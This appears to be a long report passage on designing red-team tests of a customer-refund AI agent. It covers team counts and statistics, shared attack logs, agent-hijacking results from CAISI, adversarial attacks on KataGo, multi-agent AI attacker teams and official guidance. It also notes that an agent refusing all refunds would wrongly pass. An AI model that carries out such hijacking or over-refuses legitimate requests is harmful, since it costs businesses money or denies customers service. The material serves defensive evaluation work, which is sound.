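The Capture the Flag testers needed six hours to learn to win consistently, while the average Arena team played 2.3 games. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. A half-hour session would probably miss a weakness that takes a day to understand. If the testers' success rate is still rising after 20 hours, the company does not yet know what a persistent group could do.

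Secrecy is a weak defence. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker did better once it knew how a defence worked. But giving every test group full details would exaggerate the risk from ordinary customers, so the company should report results from the fully informed groups separately.

The agent should stay the same during a round so that all groups face the same target. After repairing it, the company should bring back the original attackers and also recruit new ones. The original attackers can look for variations on the old weakness, and the new ones may try something else. Some of the new attackers should get the unrepaired agent without knowing it. If the success rate falls, comparing their results with those of the other new attackers shows whether the repair worked or the new attackers were less skilled.

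Replaying old attacks is not enough to test a repair. Tseng and colleagues report that after KataGo had learned to stop the original ring attack, training the adversary further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. This training used 8% as much computing as the defence.

Changing the situation may protect language-model agents less than it protected the Capture the Flag agents. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes its attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The red team developed the attacks on some office tasks and tested them on others. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting.

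The wording of the instructions can affect the results too. Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker write attacks from 45 versions of real red-team instructions. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The versions with examples came from different original exercises, so something else about those exercises may explain the gap. Giving every group the same instructions takes almost no effort and keeps differences in wording from affecting the comparison.

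The company should also decide what counts as a success before the test begins, as *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends. For example, the company has to decide whether the agent has failed if it gives a $5 goodwill credit to a customer who lied.

### How many teams a test needs

In the Arena, 29 of 3,193 teams won at least one game, or about 0.9%. If 0.9% of teams can beat a system, the chance that *n* independent teams all fail is 0.991^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one win, this has to fall to 5%:

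*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.991 ≈ 330.

If 0.9% of teams can exploit a weakness, a test with ten teams would miss it 91% of the time. The number of teams needed depends heavily on how good they are. If practice raised the share that can win to 10%, 29 teams would be enough for a 95% chance of finding the weakness. A company with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from 30 well-practised teams than from 300 that each play for an hour.

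If every team fails, the system may still have a weakness. Let *p* be the true share of teams that can beat it. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which *n* failures in a row have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 30 failures, up to about 10% of similar teams might still be able to win. After 300 failures, the limit is about 1%.

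Both calculations assume that the teams are independent, but teams that share a log are not, because if one reports that an idea failed, the others may drop it too. Thirty teams with one log are therefore closer to one trial than to 30, so the company would need several groups of teams, each with its own log, to draw conclusions about this condition.

Sharing can also greatly increase the damage from a weakness that the company already knows about. Suppose that the agent loses 1% of its encounters. Then a fifth of its opponents copy a method that works 90% of the time, while the rest carry on as before. The agent now loses

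0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90% = 18.8%

of its encounters, or about 19%. The agent itself has not changed. Its losses would double if only slightly more than 1% of opponents copied the method. If a repair cut the method's success rate to 10%, the total would fall to 2.8%. How many people would copy the method is a judgement, although the teams with shared logs give some idea of how easily it spreads.

Measuring how much communication helps takes more groups than finding a weakness does. If 50% of the groups whose members work alone succeed and 80% of the teams do, a test needs about 40 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 60% of the teams succeed, it needs nearly 400 of each.

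### What to report

The company should report the share of groups that had succeeded by each time point, along with the number of messages they sent. It should report each type of harm separately, because a single average can hide large differences between them. CAISI tried attacks on five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have brought the rate close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

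Groups of three are a practical starting point for comparing success with and without communication. Repeating the test with groups of six or twelve would show whether the benefit of communication grows with team size or levels off. Each size needs its own comparison groups whose members work alone.

**The worst repeatable loss** is the largest average loss that a written-down method causes when other people use it. The company should measure it in new trials, because a method can look good by luck. Suppose that attackers try 100 methods five times each, and every method really works 20% of the time. There is a 49% chance that at least one method will succeed four or five times. For the refund agent, the loss should be in dollars, since a method that works half the time for $500 is worse than one that always works for $5.

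To show whether a repair holds, the company should report how often new attackers succeed against the old and repaired versions, and how long the original attackers took to find another attack that works. A repair achieves little if it stops the old method but attackers succeed with a variation within an hour.

### What evaluators and official guidance ask for

Most human red-teaming exercises do not test coordinated attackers. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises and classified 19 by whether people worked together. People worked individually in 14 of those and in teams in 5. The review also lists 13 design choices that can affect results, including pay, expertise and time limits, but not whether attackers work together. Test designers could therefore follow the list closely and still leave out coordination.

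CAISI recommends several parts of the proposed test: attacks built for the particular model, repeated attempts and separate results for each task. In the office tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks together, but CAISI did not compare the team with people working alone. CAISI's later post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also supports public contests as a way to see how agents hold up against people who keep changing their methods.

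Other recent US guidance deals with different problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators of advanced agents. ("Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI.) The practices concern significant actions that agents take without being told to. The document's definition of these actions excludes any directed by an adversary, so it would not cover a group that tricks an agent into paying out refunds. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

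In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and invited comments until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The announcement does not mention the number of attackers or how they communicate, and both would be useful additions to the classification. IAPS (2024), an AI policy institute, had already asked NIST for guidance on simulating well-resourced and persistent adversaries, though such an adversary could be one person.

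In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has more detailed rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it agree to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The evaluation rules do not mention coordinated attackers, but a developer that identifies organised misuse as a risk could hardly match those abilities with a few testers working alone. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. According to the research centre CSET, red-teaming is one of several evaluation methods, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people.

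The Code's security rules do describe an organised opponent, equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. However, these are outsiders who might break into a developer's systems, not customers who might manipulate an agent. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter also applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A shop that built a refund agent on one of those models would not have to follow it.

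AI laboratories have moved towards testing their systems against more persistent attackers. Anthropic has published success rates for up to 200 attempts, and OpenAI has trained a model to look for weaknesses. These methods measure persistence, but not what people gain by communicating. Neither these methods nor the official guidance requires comparing coordinated attackers with people working alone.

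### Can teams of AI agents stand in for people?

AI attackers are cheap, and a tester can control exactly what they tell each other. They can also be effective. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a team that succeeded 96.2% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using separate agents to plan attacks, carry them out, check the results and improve the wording. This does not show how human teams, or a single agent with the same computing budget, would have done on the same tasks.

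*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) simulates groups of agents in scenarios modelled on human societies to find weaknesses that appear only when several agents interact. Such simulations could help a company find problems that a test with one attacker and one conversation would miss.

But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent attackers. If they all fail to exploit the agent, the 3/*n* rule would make it look safer than it is. An AI attacker may also refuse to attack. Feffer and colleagues' attacker refused to write attacks with reasoning on, so they had to switch reasoning off. They say simulations cannot replace studies with people.

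AI attackers can also find methods that people struggle to use, such as the gift attack on KataGo. They can miss methods that a crowd of people finds, as happened in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

The company could use AI teams to search widely first and then ask people to try the most promising methods. At least some human groups should start without seeing those methods, in case the AI teams have missed something obvious to people. If AI and human teams attack the same version of the agent, the company can check whether the AI results predict the human ones. Until someone has made that comparison, AI teams are better for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. The exception is an agent that will face AI attackers once deployed, because the AI teams then resemble some of its real attackers.

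### Cost, exposure and realism

Testing an agent against coordinated people is expensive. A test with 40 coordinated teams and 40 comparison groups would need 240 people, and paying each of them $30 an hour for 20 hours would cost $144,000. That is too much for many small companies, but less than the $171,800 prize pool of the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge. A smaller test can still find weaknesses, but if it used ten teams and all of them failed, up to about a quarter of similar teams might still be able to succeed.

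Companies can reduce the cost of testing by first running a cheap check to choose which situations human testers should spend time on. Gross and colleagues' comparison of agents' forecasts follows the same principle, though they did not design it for human attackers.

A test also teaches people how to beat the agent, and others could copy the attacks from a shared log. The company can limit this risk by testing a separate copy of the agent with fake money, requiring confidentiality, and publishing success rates without the methods. Feffer and colleagues similarly share their raw attacks only on request. These measures don't guarantee secrecy among 240 people, but cancelling the test would leave any weakness in place for customers to discover. If the company finds a weakness it cannot repair, it should limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

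Paid attackers with 20 hours to work are very different from ordinary customers, so the results should not be used to forecast everyday losses. They estimate what a motivated group could do, and such groups exist, as the journalists who tricked Claudius showed without being offered a prize. Real groups may also have months instead of 20 hours, so the test could understate the risk. Reporting how success varies with effort lets readers judge which results apply to the people they expect an agent to face.

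### From games to open-ended work

Tseng and colleagues point out that it should be easier to build a robust system for Go than for most other tasks. Go programs play far better than people, and each turn offers a limited set of moves. A refund agent is not far better than people at its work, and its customers can write anything. Since developers have struggled to protect Go programs, they should not expect a few rounds of repair to make an agent safe in open-ended work.

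A company that deploys an agent has defences that a Go program lacks. It can cap refunds, slow down suspicious requests, block accounts or ask an employee to step in. An exploit that works 90% of the time may cost the company little if each success is worth $5 and the company notices after the tenth. The test should therefore include these protections, but some groups should face the agent without them so that the company can see whether the agent or the protections are stopping the attacks.

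Success is also harder to define outside games, because an agent that refused every refund would pass any test that counted only false payments. Oathout and colleagues stress that refusing a legitimate request is a failure too. The company should mix honest customers in with the attackers and report how many of the honest ones the agent turned away.

The game results are most useful for deciding what to vary in a test. They give good reasons to let people practise, keep the agent fixed during a round, and bring in new attackers after a repair. They do not show that six hours is enough for a refund agent, or that 0.9% of teams would beat it. The company has to measure those numbers itself, and again when it changes the model, the agent's tools or the agent's refund limit.
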